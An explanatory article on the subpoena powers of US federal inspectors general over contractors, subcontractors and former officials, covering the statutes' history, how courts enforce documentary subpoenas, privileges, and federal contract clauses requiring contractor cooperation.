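# Subpoena power of inspectors general over contractors and former officials

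## What inspectors general are and why people outside government are hard to reach

An inspector general (IG) heads a US federal agency's independent office for audits and investigations, called the office of inspector general (OIG). The office is part of the agency whose spending and conduct it examines, and the IG reports to both the agency head and Congress. There are now seventy OIGs, including those at the Department of Defense and the Library of Congress. Their staff can read nearly anything in their own agency's files. Nearly all OIGs can also subpoena documents from private companies, but very few can compel people outside the federal government to answer questions.

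### What the offices do

The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, has examined long waits for appointments through an audit, an inspection and an investigation. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, uses these reviews to explain how the types of IG work differ. The audit tested wait-time data from several medical centres in one regional network. The inspection looked at access and quality of care in the VA's Alaska health system. The investigation focused on individual employees at the medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, who had allegedly manipulated wait times to meet scheduling goals.

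Audits and inspections usually end in recommendations about how a programme should run. An investigation examines whether a particular employee, contractor or grantee (a body that receives federal grant money) did something wrong, and it can lead to a prosecution, a dismissal or a ban on further contracts. Most IG offices must post their audits and inspections online within three days of giving the final version to the agency head. Twice a year, they also send Congress a summary that includes the recommendations the agency has yet to carry out. When an IG finds a flagrant problem, the agency head must pass the IG's report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days, but can add comments. Officials call this a seven-day letter.

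An IG who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must tell the Attorney General, and Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. The agency decides on any discipline. An agency head may not give an IG any part of a programme to run, because the IG would then be auditing their own work.

With the Attorney General's authorisation, some OIG agents may carry firearms, make arrests without a warrant for certain offences, and carry out searches that a judge has approved. These powers do not allow them to make a retired official answer questions.

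### Three statutes in three years

The State Department had an "Inspector General and Comptroller" from 1959, and the Secretary of Agriculture created an inspector general (IG) by administrative order in 1962. The modern office dates from 1976, when Congress created an IG at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In the closing days of the session, the Senate added the provision to an unrelated bill that the House had passed to release 0.48 acres of land in Salt Lake County, Utah, so that a children's hospital could give it up for street works. Both chambers passed the amended bill without debate.

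A budget office memo to President Ford, in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976), traces the idea for the office to congressional investigations of fraud in Medicaid, the state-run health programme for people on low incomes. The administration had not wanted the office at first. James Lynn, the budget director, told Ford that the department had already merged its audit and investigation units on its own, and he objected to several provisions, including the IG's right to complain to Congress about cuts in the office's budget request. He still recommended signing the bill, partly because the public might see a veto as a lack of concern about fraud.

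*Public Law 94-505* (1976) gave the new IG access to the department's own records and the power to subpoena records held elsewhere. The following year, *Public Law 95-91*, which created the Department of Energy, gave that department's IG similar access and the same kind of subpoena power, but allowed thirty days instead of seven to report a flagrant abuse to the congressional committees.

The *Inspector General Act of 1978* then extended the model to twelve more agencies, among them the Department of Labor, NASA and the VA's predecessor. The Senate committee behind the bill saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in leaving audits under the control of the person whose programmes were being examined. Congress therefore barred agency heads from stopping an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, though it has since allowed some exceptions for national security. When President Carter signed the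 Act, he called the new officials "perhaps the most important new tools in the fight against fraud", according to the *IG Act History* of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the federal offices.

None of the three statutes expressly included the power to make a witness appear and testify. Congress wanted to catch fraud in large spending programmes, where the evidence is often an invoice or a claim form, and a subpoena for records works fairly well for this.

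### Seventy offices

The number of offices grew mostly through amendments to the 1978 Act. The largest single jump came in 1988, when Congress added some thirty smaller agencies, whose heads appoint the IG and can remove the IG. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 70 statutory IG offices were operating in July 2026. The 1978 Act governs 63 of them:

- 33 "establishment" IGs, at cabinet departments and larger agencies. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent.
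- 30 "designated federal entity" IGs, at smaller bodies such as boards and commissions, and at some of the intelligence agencies within the Department of Defense, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Seven other permanent IGs work under their own statutes. Five serve legislative branch agencies, such as the Library of Congress and the Capitol Police, one oversees the Central Intelligence Agency, and one oversees the intelligence community as a whole. The total leaves out the IGs of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who have a separate, older history. It also counts offices, not the people who lead them. President Trump removed a Senate-confirmed IG 17 times in 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), and left most of those posts vacant for months.

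Congress has also occasionally created special inspectors general to oversee one subject for a limited period, such as the bank rescue that began in 2008, the reconstruction of Afghanistan and federal lending during the pandemic. No special IG is operating now. This matters for projects that several agencies share, because a special IG could trace spending across departments, while most permanent IGs can examine only their own. For instance, the IG for Afghanistan reconstruction audited the training of Afghan forces across the whole government, whereas the Department of Defense's IG could examine only that department's part.

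### Kinds of subpoena

A subpoena is a legal order to provide evidence. A documentary subpoena is an order to hand over documents, data or objects. A testimonial subpoena is an order to appear and answer questions, usually under oath.

A subpoena is "administrative" when an agency issues it under a statute, without prior approval from a judge or a grand jury (the panel of citizens that hears evidence before serious federal charges). According to the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2006), such a subpoena may require papers, testimony, or both, depending on what Congress has allowed the agency to demand. A U.S. Department of Justice report to Congress on these powers likewise excluded grand jury subpoenas and any tool that needs a judge's approval first.

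Many agencies besides the IGs have subpoena power. Just Security objected in *No Warrant, No Problem* that agencies can obtain highly sensitive information without a judge's advance approval or probable cause to suspect a crime. That concern is relevant to every proposal to expand what IGs can demand.

IGs issue administrative subpoenas, which most offices can use only to obtain documents. If the recipient refuses, the IG has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. The 1978 Act, as amended and codified in the U.S. Code, also lets an IG administer an oath to any person, so a willing witness can give sworn testimony with full legal effect. But most IGs cannot compel an unwilling witness to appear.

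### Three groups of people

How much an IG can learn from a person depends first on who employs that person. Current federal employees are the easiest to reach. An IG may not subpoena a federal agency and does not need to, because the agency has to open its records. *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that the subpoena power does not extend to federal employees because they must already comply with an IG's requests for information. In the Salisbury case, a scheduler on the VA's payroll who got a call from the IG's investigators had a duty to cooperate, and the VA could discipline a scheduler who did not. A person who has moved from one federal agency to another is still a current employee.

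Contractors and their staff are a harder case. A contractor is a private firm or person that the government pays under a contract, and a subcontractor is one that the contractor pays. An IG can still examine how they spent federal money and subpoena their books. CIGIE (2021), writing to the budget office about what IGs wanted from Congress, gave the example of a subcontractor suspected of defrauding a federally funded programme. The subcontractor has no direct contract with the government, and the IG has limited recourse if its employees refuse to talk. A direct contract can help, since the government may write a duty to cooperate into it, but that duty depends on what the agency and the firm agreed.

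The last group is people who have left federal employment. An employee under investigation can suddenly create this problem by resigning. If a scheduler in a case like Salisbury's resigns the day before an interview, the scheduler generally no longer has a duty to cooperate, because that duty came with the job. CIGIE told the budget office that a resignation can limit an audit or investigation into everything the employee used to be responsible for. The Congressional Research Service reported that employees' ability to stymie investigations by leaving had been a "particularly frustrating problem" for those concerned with oversight.

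| Person | Papers | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal employee | The agency must give access; the IG needs no subpoena | The employee must cooperate |
| Contractor, subcontractor or their staff | The IG can subpoena them | Usually voluntary, unless a contract adds a duty |
| Former official | The agency keeps its own files; the IG can subpoena what the person took away | Usually voluntary |

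As the bottom two rows show, an IG can compel documents from almost anyone outside the federal government but can usually only request testimony. Congress has given a few IG offices, including the Department of Defense's, the power to subpoena testimony as well.

An IG who cannot compel testimony from a former official can still obtain the emails and memos that person left on the agency's systems, and can still question former colleagues who work there. Invoices and bank records may be enough to show whether a firm billed twice for the same work. Documents are much less useful for showing why an official chose one supplier over another, or what two people agreed in a conversation that neither wrote down. They can also mislead an investigator who has nobody to ask about them.

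IGs clearly think that lacking the power to compel testimony does serious harm. In October 2021 three of them, including Michael Horowitz of the Department of Justice and Allison Lerner, then CIGIE's chair, told a Senate committee that every office should have this power. According to Government Executive (2021), they argued that offices without it cannot get potentially critical evidence from former employees, contractors' and grantees' staff and other outsiders unless those people volunteer it. These officials were asking for more power for their own offices, and CIGIE's letter to the budget office describes types of cases but doesn't count the reviews that a silent witness has spoiled. But the legal gap is real, and the Congressional Research Service, which had nothing to gain from the change, described it similarly.

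### When the work moves to private firms

The table also shows what happens when an agency pays a company to do work its own staff used to do. If an agency's engineers maintain a computer system and it fails, the IG can read their messages on the agency's servers and question each of them. If the agency hires a firm for the same job, the messages are on the firm's servers, so the IG has to subpoena them and may have to defend the subpoena in court. The firm's engineers can decline to be interviewed unless the contract requires the firm to make them available. The official who manages the contract still has to answer questions, but may know only what the firm chose to report.

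In this example, the IG's powers haven't changed and the public may be paying just as much for the system, but the people who know how it works are now outside government and can decline to talk. The more of a programme an agency contracts out, the more of its witnesses are in that position, and a subcontractor's staff are harder to reach than the main contractor's. The problem is especially strong in AI development because private firms build the leading models. If a federal project relied on those models, most of its engineers and most of the records of their work would be inside those companies.

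## The subpoena for documents and how courts enforce it

When a firm won't voluntarily hand over its records of a government project, an inspector general (IG) can subpoena them under a provision of the Inspector General Act that is now section 406(a)(4) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The provision covers nearly every kind of record, and judges usually enforce the subpoenas. But an IG cannot punish a firm for ignoring a subpoena, and judges have refused to enforce subpoenas from IGs who took over their agency's routine work instead of checking how well the agency did it.

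### What an IG can demand

The paragraph lets an IG require people to produce information, documents, reports, answers, records, accounts, papers and other data. In 2008 Congress added that the data can be "in any medium", including electronic storage, and added "any tangible thing" to the list. An IG can therefore subpoena a laptop or a faulty aircraft part.

The word "answers" in the list might allow an IG to send a company written questions and require replies. An answer already written down is a document or record anyway, so the word seems to add nothing unless it covers new answers. But other words in the list also overlap (it is hard to say how "papers" differ from "documents"), and "production" usually means handing over things that already exist. The U.S. Department of Justice took the narrow view in its report to Congress on administrative subpoenas, describing the Act as authorising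 only documentary requests.

*Winters Ranch Partnership v. Viadero* (1997) gives the wider view some support. Judge Dennis ordered a Texas family of sheep and goat ranchers to comply with subpoenas from the Department of Agriculture's IG. The items the family still owed included explanations of the abbreviations and codes in its ledgers. Unless the family already had a key to its codes, someone would have had to write those explanations. But the family mainly argued that the IG had no authority to investigate it at all, so the judges never had to decide what "answers" means.

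An IG can therefore reasonably try short written questions about what a record means, though a firm that refuses to answer has a respectable argument. Even on the wider reading, written questions are a poor substitute for an interview, because the firm's lawyers would draft the replies and the IG could not follow up on evasive ones. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already held in *United States v. Iannone* (1979) that this paragraph of the statute does not let an IG make a witness appear.

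An IG can subpoena only what is "necessary in the performance of the functions" that the Act assigns. A neighbouring paragraph lets an IG open any investigation that is necessary or desirable "in the judgment of the Inspector General". The subpoena paragraph doesn't include that phrase, so a judge could in principle decide independently what an IG needs, but judges have treated "necessary" as close in meaning to "relevant". The word "functions" has been a bigger obstacle for IGs, because it ties every subpoena to their job of auditing and investigating the agency's programmes.

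The paragraph ends by requiring IGs to use "procedures other than subpoenas" with federal agencies. This matters little within an IG's own agency, because the IG's right to see records there overrides other laws unless Congress has expressly limited that IG's access. But an IG can only ask another agency for help, which that agency's head must give as far as is practicable and as existing law and regulations allow. If the other agency refuses unreasonably, the IG's remedy is to report the refusal to the head of the IG's own agency. If the VA's IG is investigating a medical supplier that also sells to the Department of Labor, the IG can go to court to get the supplier's emails, but not to get Labor's file on the supplier.

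State and territorial governments have no such protection. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General Deskbook*, a casebook on the law governing IGs, includes a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit enforced a subpoena against the governor of the Northern Mariana Islands, a US commonwealth in the Pacific. The governor had argued that an audit of the islands' records would intrude on their right to self-government.

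### From the IG's signature to a contempt order

No judge reviews an IG's subpoena before it goes out, but most agencies with subpoena powers have their own approval steps, in which officials check that the demand is lawful and no broader than necessary. The subpoena lists the records and sets a date for producing them. For instance, the Railroad Retirement Board's IG directed the Burlington Northern railroad's "Keeper of Records" to bring payroll and other files on 14 August 1990.

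If the company ignores the subpoena's deadline, there is no automatic penalty. The IG has to ask the Justice Department to go to court, because its lawyers handle litigation for the government. This is awkward when the department itself has an interest in the case. The local US attorney, who heads the department's office in the district, can decline the request. Before agreeing, the office checks whether the IG has authority for the investigation and followed the right procedure.

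A government lawyer then files a petition in a federal district court, and the judge usually orders the company to "show cause", meaning to explain why it should not have to comply. This process, called summary enforcement, normally involves no trial and gives the company little chance to question the IG. Burlington Northern tried to get more by sending the IG's office written questions, requests for documents and notices that it wanted to take sworn testimony. The district judge told the IG to cooperate, and the IG asked the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, to intervene. The appeals judges cancelled the order and said the case might need a "limited, measured amount" of such discovery at most.

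A judge who finds the subpoena valid orders the company to obey it. The company risks a penalty, for contempt of court, only if it defies that order. The Inspector General Act sets no specific punishment, so judges use their general powers. They can fine a company for each day it refuses and jail an individual until he or she complies. In *University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey v. Corrigan*, Chief Judge Scirica (2003) explained that the losing side can appeal at once because, unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, there is no trial for the appeal to delay.

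A subpoena recipient can also sue before the IG does. Burlington Northern, the Texas ranchers and the New Jersey university all did, and in each case the IG responded by asking the same court to enforce the subpoena. The university wanted the court to forbid the whole audit, but Scirica held that it was too soon because the IG had only decided to investigate. The university could still contest the subpoenas themselves.

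Summary enforcement can take years. In the ranchers' case, the IG issued subpoenas in February 1995 and won in the appeals court in October 1997. The Department of Defense IG subpoenaed a shipping contractor in March 2011 and got a ruling in November 2012. *United States v. California Rural Legal Assistance, Inc* (Sullivan, 2011) ruled in November 2011 on a petition whose case number dates from 2007. These are the disputes that went furthest, and cases where a company complies after a phone call don't produce a judgment. Still, a firm with good lawyers and a plausible objection can delay an investigation by two years or more, while witnesses change jobs and forget things.

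Justice Department researchers identified about 335 administrative subpoena powers across the executive branch and described the IGs' power as the most used. The law that ordered the study required annual counts only for the power that the Attorney General uses in health care fraud cases.

### What a judge checks

The Supreme Court developed the test for administrative subpoenas in cases about other agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Judge King (1993) stated the usual version in *Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General*. The subpoena must fall within the agency's legal authority, the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry, and the demand must not be unreasonably broad or burdensome. Other judges add that the agency must have followed the procedure in its statute and must not already have the information.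 Even a subpoena that meets these conditions fails if the agency's real purpose is improper, such as harassment.

A subpoena for documents does not require probable cause, the reasonable basis for suspecting a crime that police need for a search warrant. The Supreme Court has reasoned that agencies often issue subpoenas to find out whether they have grounds for suspicion, so requiring those grounds first would defeat the purpose. A subpoena is also less intrusive than a search, because no agent enters the building and the recipient can go to court before handing anything over. In 1950, the Court wrote that an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

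Judges defer heavily to agencies on relevance. They accept an agency's view of what is relevant unless it is "obviously wrong", according to the Justice Department's summary of the case law. In *United States v. Aero Mayflower Transit Co.* (1986), a case about moving companies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used an older and even looser standard. The judge had to order production unless the material was "plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of the agency.

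Complaints about burden and secrecy rarely succeed either. In a 1999 case, the oil company Chevron resisted handing over confidential business information. The Fifth Circuit enforced the subpoena, relying on a protective order and on the IG's promise not to disclose material that would help competitors. Legal Services for New York City, a federally funded group that represents poor clients, objected that a subpoena would reveal who those clients were. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order to comply in 2001 because it thought there was only a remote chance that anyone could link a client's name to the subject of the client's case.

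A company that wants to win therefore does best to argue that the IG had no business conducting the investigation at all.

### IGs who did the agency's job

Burlington Northern made that argument and won. The Railroad Retirement Board pays pensions and unemployment benefits to railroad workers out of taxes on their employers. The Board had the power to audit railroads' unemployment contributions but had never used it. Instead, it compared the wages each railroad reported to the Board with those it reported to the IRS, and left the auditing to the IRS.

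The Board's IG thought this was inadequate and in September 1988 began to audit the railroads himself. He found that every railroad in the first round had misreported pay and underpaid its taxes. He then signed an agreement with the IRS to send it his findings and a yearly list of the railroads he planned to review. When he told Burlington Northern in March 1990 that it was next, the company refused to take part and said he was acting as a regulator.

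The inspector general lost because of his own explanations. His letters described the audit as part of a programme to check tax contributions. Two weeks after notifying the company, he told a House subcommittee that his staff had audited 13 railroads and hoped to audit the largest ones every five or six years. He also recommended that his office collect the taxes. After the company objected, the Justice Department advised him that an audit would be lawful if its purpose was to test how well the Board did its work, and he began to call it a "spot check" of the Board's methods. The district judge did not believe the new explanation, and the appeals court saw no clear error in that finding.

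Judge King held that an IG may not conduct routine compliance audits as part of a long-term plan when the law gives that job to the agency. She cited the Act's ban on giving an IG part of a programme to run. If the IG took over tax compliance, King wrote, nobody would be left to "watch the watchdog". She also relied on a 1989 memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office had concluded that an IG can investigate how an agency regulates private parties but generally cannot regulate them itself.

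Representative Silvio Conte questioned that memorandum in Congress, and James Richards and William Fields argued in a law review that its conclusion might be legally defensible but could cause confusion. The IG had also found real underpayment that the Board had missed, which is a little uncomfortable. King answered that the Board could start auditing whenever it liked, and that an IG could still audit a railroad he suspected of fraud, or audit one as a real test of the Board's methods.

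The second defeat involved truck drivers' hours. In 1998 the Transportation Department's IG joined the department's Office of Motor Carriers in safety reviews of five trucking companies, partly to find falsified driving logs. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the IG's officials claimed authority under the Inspector General Act, obtained search warrants and seized the companies' documents. In *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* (2001), Chief Judge Edwards wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the IG had no lawful authority to do this. The IG had "merely lent his search and seizure authority" to ordinary safety enforcement, and the government had to return everything it took.

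These were searches, but the reasoning also applies to subpoenas, since an IG can use either power only for the functions that Congress assigned. Congress passed a law in 1999 that mentioned the Transportation IG's investigations of "fraudulent or other criminal activity", and the Treasury casebook treats the problem as solved for later cases. The D.C. Circuit, however, found the wording ambiguous and declined to interpret it until the government had used it against someone.

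The subject of the investigation can also limit the subpoena power. In 1987 a federal judge in Maryland refused to enforce an IG's subpoena to a crisis centre because the investigation concerned national security, not fraud, waste or inefficiency in the agency.

### IGs who repeated the agency's checks

The ranchers in *Winters Ranch* tried to use the railroad's argument. The Department of Agriculture paid wool and mohair producers when market prices fell too low, and from 1991 it capped each person's payments, at $200,000 in the first year. David Winters had received about $425,000 for 1989 and $596,000 for 1990. After the cap took effect, he, his wife and their two children formed a partnership, and officials accepted them as four separate producers. The family received a combined total of about $670,000 for 1991.

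The department's IG wanted to know whether the agency that ran the programme was catching people who evaded the cap. The IG chose six producers based on past payments above $200,000 and large payments to newcomers. The Winters family cooperated for several months. The IG then found differences between how the ranch worked and what the family had told the agency, and reported them to the agency, which opened its own review. The family then said it would deal only with the agency, and the IG issued subpoenas.

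A district judge ruled for the family, but the Fifth Circuit reversed. Judge Dennis wrote that an IG does not take over an agency's duties by copying its methods, because the agency continues to do its own job. He also doubted that an IG could measure the accuracy of the agency's checks without repeating some of them. The railroad IG had planned to audit nearly the whole industry indefinitely, filling a gap the Board had left, whereas the wool IG had looked at six producers over three marketing years. By the time of the ruling, the IG and the agency had both concluded that in each of those years the family had received money it was not entitled to.

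Six ranches are plainly a sample, but the New Jersey hospitals in *Corrigan* were part of a much larger audit. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays teaching hospitals for the salaries of junior doctors and pays senior doctors separately for treating patients. An audit of the University of Pennsylvania's health system had found senior doctors billing for work that the juniors did, and the system paid $30 million to settle possible claims. The Department of Health and Human Services' IG then began to audit a large number of teaching hospitals across the country.

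The University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey refused, and the IG subpoenaed it. The university argued that these were routine compliance audits and that the IG needed a specific allegation of fraud. It said the IG had admitted to having no evidence of fraud at its hospitals. Scirica and the Third Circuit found nothing in the Act that requires an allegation. Congress told IGs to prevent and detect fraud, so they can look for it where nobody has complained. The insurance companies that processed Medicare bills also audited hospitals, but the court did not object to the overlap.

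The hospitals had a reasonable grievance. They disagreed with the IG about whether the rules before July 1996 required a senior doctor to be in the room, and the department's general counsel had admitted that the department had explained the standard inconsistently for decades. They also said the audit would cost them over $1 million. Scirica called their questions about its fairness "profoundly serious", but held that they could raise them only if the government later took action against the hospitals.

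In discussing *Burlington Northern*, Scirica suggested that an IG may be taking over a forbidden duty when the agency has stopped performing it. Oddly, that would make an IG's authority strongest when repeating work the agency already does, and weaker when the agency has neglected the work altogether. An IG can still report the neglect to Congress and audit a few firms to show what it costs, but cannot permanently take over the work.

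The four results also fit a distinction between parties with a financial link to a federal programme and parties that are only regulated. The railroads paid into a federal programme, and the ranchers and hospitals received federal money, while the truckers only had to follow safety rules. King didn't decide her case on this basis, but the 1989 memorandum was specifically about private parties that receive no federal funds, and Scirica stressed that the hospitals were "part of the Medicare program" as well as subject to its rules. A contractor is in the same position as the hospitals, so it will struggle to persuade a judge that an IG has no authority to ask how it spent the agency's money. A company that only holds a licence from the agency has a much better chance.

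### Subpoenas that also help prosecutors

IGs have to report suspected crimes to the Attorney General, so an IG and a prosecutor often want the same files. The prosecutor could get them with a grand jury subpoena, but strict secrecy rules would then limit who may see them. An IG's subpoena avoids those rules. The Justice Department has said that its own health care subpoenas, which work similarly, let its criminal and civil lawyers share documents without serving a company with two demands for the same papers.

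The moving companies in *Aero Mayflower* objected to this when the Department of Defense's IG subpoenaed them, arguing that the investigation really belonged to the Justice Department. The trial judge found the IG's purpose proper, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit agreed. The court did not think it mattered how far prosecutors had guided the request, as long as the IG wanted the information for the IG's own duties. The Treasury casebook summarises the ruling more broadly, as allowing the subpoenas even if the IG is merely a conduit for a Justice Department investigation. The narrower version is safer to rely on, because an IG with no interest of their own in the records would be in much the same position as the Transportation IG, who used his powers for someone else's enforcement work.

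An IG can also continue investigating after prosecutors have taken the case. In 1980, a New Jersey federal court contrasted IGs with the IRS, which loses its power to pursue a civil inquiry once the Justice Department begins a criminal one. Files that a company gives to an IG's auditor can therefore end up in front of a jury, even if the subpoena's covering letter mentions only an audit.

### Internal audits and lawyers' advice

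Many large contractors employ their own auditors to check their billing. An IG would want to read the results, which may list problems the firm has already found. Firms argue that their auditors will write less frankly if the government reads every draft.

The leading case is *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corp.* (1986). The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks what defence contractors charge, wanted internal audit reports from the manufacturer Westinghouse and asked the Department of Defense's IG to subpoena them. The Third Circuit enforced the subpoena, relying on the broad subpoena power that Congress gave the IG to fight fraud, waste and abuse. It rejected the objection that the IG was acting for another office, because the audit agency was examining what the government paid a contractor, which was also the IG's responsibility.

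Two years later the contract auditors used their own subpoena to seek similar reports from the shipbuilder Newport News. The Fourth Circuit refused to enforce it because Congress had given the auditors a narrower power that covered cost records. The court added that an IG was "equipped for this task" when the government needed a broad investigation into a contractor's efficiency and honesty.

A firm can withhold communications covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice and the advice itself, even when a subpoena is valid. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can withhold what an engineer told its lawyer about a failed test but not the test data. The clause that lets an IG see an agency's records despite other laws appears only in the paragraph on agency records, so it doesn't override a private firm's privileges.

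Firms often claim attorney-client privilege for internal investigations, and whether they succeed depends on who ran the investigation and why. In *U.S. v. ISS Marine Services, Inc* (Howell, 2012), the Department of Defense's IG wanted an internal audit report from a shipping contractor. The company had consulted outside lawyers but left the investigation to its own auditors, who were not lawyers. To keep the report privileged, it had to show that it would not have created the report "but for" the need for legal advice. Judge Howell found that it had not shown this and ordered it to produce the report.

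Two years later the D.C. Circuit rejected the "but for" test in a case about the military contractor KBR. Under its broader rule, the privilege applies if legal advice was one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. A company whose in-house lawyers direct the investigation from the start now has a strong claim to privilege in that court, even if its compliance rules would have required an investigation anyway. ISS Marine would probably still have had difficulty, because its lawyers were so little involved. An IG is therefore better off asking for the invoices, emails and test results that the investigators read, since a company cannot make those privileged by sending them to a lawyer.

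### Records that a bank or email provider holds

An IG who wants a contractor's bank statements can subpoena the bank instead of the contractor, but the Right to Financial Privacy Act requires the government to notify the customer. The customer then has ten days from receiving the notice, or fourteen from its mailing, to object in court. The bank may not release the records until the government certifies that it has complied with the Act. A judge can let the government delay the notice in some circumstances. The Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it does not require notice to a corporation. Credit reporting companies may not release a consumer's report in response to an administrative subpoena.

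Emails have stronger protection when an outside provider stores them. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the government needs a warrant for the contents of messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. The Act allows a subpoena for older messages, but the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for those too. It is simpler for an IG to subpoena the contractor for its own email. This works less well for a former official who used a personal account, because the IG then has to ask the person under investigation for the emails.

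### When papers incriminate the person who hands them over

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. Companies don't have this privilege, because the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that it belongs to natural persons. The Court reasoned that a corporation gets its existence and powers from the state, so the state keeps a right to inspect its books. The rule also has a practical basis, since most evidence of corporate fraud is in the company's own files, and the government could hardly enforce its laws against companies that could withhold those files.

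The rule covers even very small organisations. The Court applied it in 1974 to a partner in a three-lawyer firm, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) to the only shareholder of his companies. He had to hand over their records, even though doing so might help to convict him, because he held them on the companies' behalf. However, the Court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally produced them. The sole owner of an unincorporated business has more protection, because the law treats the business and its owner as the same person.

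Individuals can sometimes refuse to hand over their own papers under the privilege against self-incrimination. The privilege does not cover the contents of a diary or memo that a person wrote voluntarily, because nobody compelled the person to write it. But the Supreme Court recognised in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that handing papers over can itself be testimony, because the person is admitting that the papers exist, that they have them, and that these are the papers the government described. The privilege applies if those admissions could incriminate the person, unless the government already knows all three things, in which case the admissions add nothing.

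Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, received a subpoena for eleven broad categories of documents. He claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege, produced 13,120 pages under a grant of immunity, and was then prosecuted based on their contents. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) because the prosecutors had not known which documents existed and had relied on him to search his memory and files for those that fit their categories.

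Hubbell's subpoena came from a grand jury, but the privilege works the same way against an IG. If an IG asks a former official for "all records relating to" a contract, the official can raise the same objection Hubbell did. The official will find it much harder to refuse if the IG already knows from the agency's servers that the official forwarded a particular memo to a home computer on a particular day, and asks for that memo.

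Courts disagree about whether former employees must hand over company papers they kept when they left. The D.C. and Eleventh Circuits have required it, reasoning that former employees still hold the papers for the company. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in 1999 that a former employee no longer acts for the company and can personally claim the privilege against self-incrimination. An engineer who left a contractor with a box of test results could therefore have to surrender it in Washington but be able to refuse in New York.

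## What contracts require of firms and their employees

An IG does not need a subpoena for records that a firm has already agreed to open. Large federal contracts usually include standard clauses that let government auditors read some of the contractor's books, and many also require the firm to make its employees available for questions. How much the firm has to open depends on the type of contract. These duties bind the firm but not its individual employees, who have made no such agreement with the government.

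The clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing. The contracting officer, who signs and manages the contract, inserts each clause when the contract meets certain conditions. IGs rely mainly on clause 52.203-13, which covers business ethics, and clause 52.215-2, which covers audits and records.

### Reporting crimes and cooperating with investigators

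The Federal Acquisition Regulation's ethics clause, *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), requires a firm to have a written code of conduct within 30 days of winning a contract and to make it available to everyone who works on the contract. If the firm has "credible evidence" that a manager, employee, agent or subcontractor committed fraud, bribery or a similar offence in connection with the contract, or violated the False Claims Act, it must tell the agency's IG in writing and send the contracting officer a copy. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from people who bill it dishonestly.

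If a software contractor finds that a manager billed the government for engineers who were working for another client, the firm must report this itself. The IG then learns of a fraud that might never have shown up in the agency's own files.

Unless an exemption applies, the firm also has 90 days to set up an ethics training programme and a system of internal controls. The controls must include a way for employees to report misconduct anonymously or confidentially, regular reviews of how the company does business, and "full cooperation" with any agency responsible for audits or investigations. Full cooperation means giving the government enough information to identify the offence and those responsible. The firm must answer investigators' requests for documents promptly and completely, and give them "access to employees with information". The duty to provide access to employees matters most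 to an IG, because the Inspector General Act contains no similar duty.

When the officials who write the FAR created the ethics rules in 2007, they moved the draft requirements on disclosure and full cooperation to a separate rulemaking. According to the Federal Register's *Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008), their first proposal would have made a firm report whenever it had reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. The standard they later adopted, "credible evidence", is a higher bar and gives a firm time to look into a rumour before telling the IG.

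The duty to cooperate is open to dispute in two ways. The definition of full cooperation begins with an offence and the people responsible for it, so an IG who is investigating fraud has a stronger claim to cooperation than one who only wants to know why a project is two years late. The definition does mention auditors, however, and auditors often are not investigating a crime. The clause also requires cooperation indirectly, by requiring the firm to have a control system that provides for it. A firm that has a good written policy but refuses one interview could therefore argue that it has complied. The obvious reply is that a control system does not provide for full cooperation if the firm ignores its own policy.

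### What a firm can keep back

The clause does not require a firm to give up attorney-client privilege or the protection for material that lawyers prepare for litigation. The firm can still run its own investigation and defend itself in any dispute over the contract. If the firm's lawyers directed an internal inquiry into the billing manager, the IG probably cannot get the report, as with a subpoena, but the firm must still hand over the timesheets and make available the people who filled them in.

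The clause does not require any officer or employee to waive the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The firm must give the IG access to the billing manager, but the manager can appear, give a name and decline to answer anything that might be incriminating. The clause also does not prevent the firm or the manager from bringing a lawyer.

### Small firms, commercial sales and subcontractors

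Agencies put the clause in contracts that they expect to exceed $7.5 million and to last at least 120 days, according to CustomsMobile's *Contract clauses* (2026), an online copy of the federal rules. But the paragraph on internal controls, which contains the duty of full cooperation, does not apply if the firm won the contract as a small business or if the agency is buying a commercial product or service (roughly, one also sold on the open market).

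Firms exempted because they sell commercial products still have to write a code of conduct and report crimes, but they have not promised to give an IG access to their staff. A company with a $500 million contract for ordinary cloud storage can therefore owe an IG less cooperation than a company with an $8 million contract for custom software. The exemption makes some sense for a firm selling the government the same chairs it sells to everyone else, but less when the commercial product is the most important part of a federal programme.

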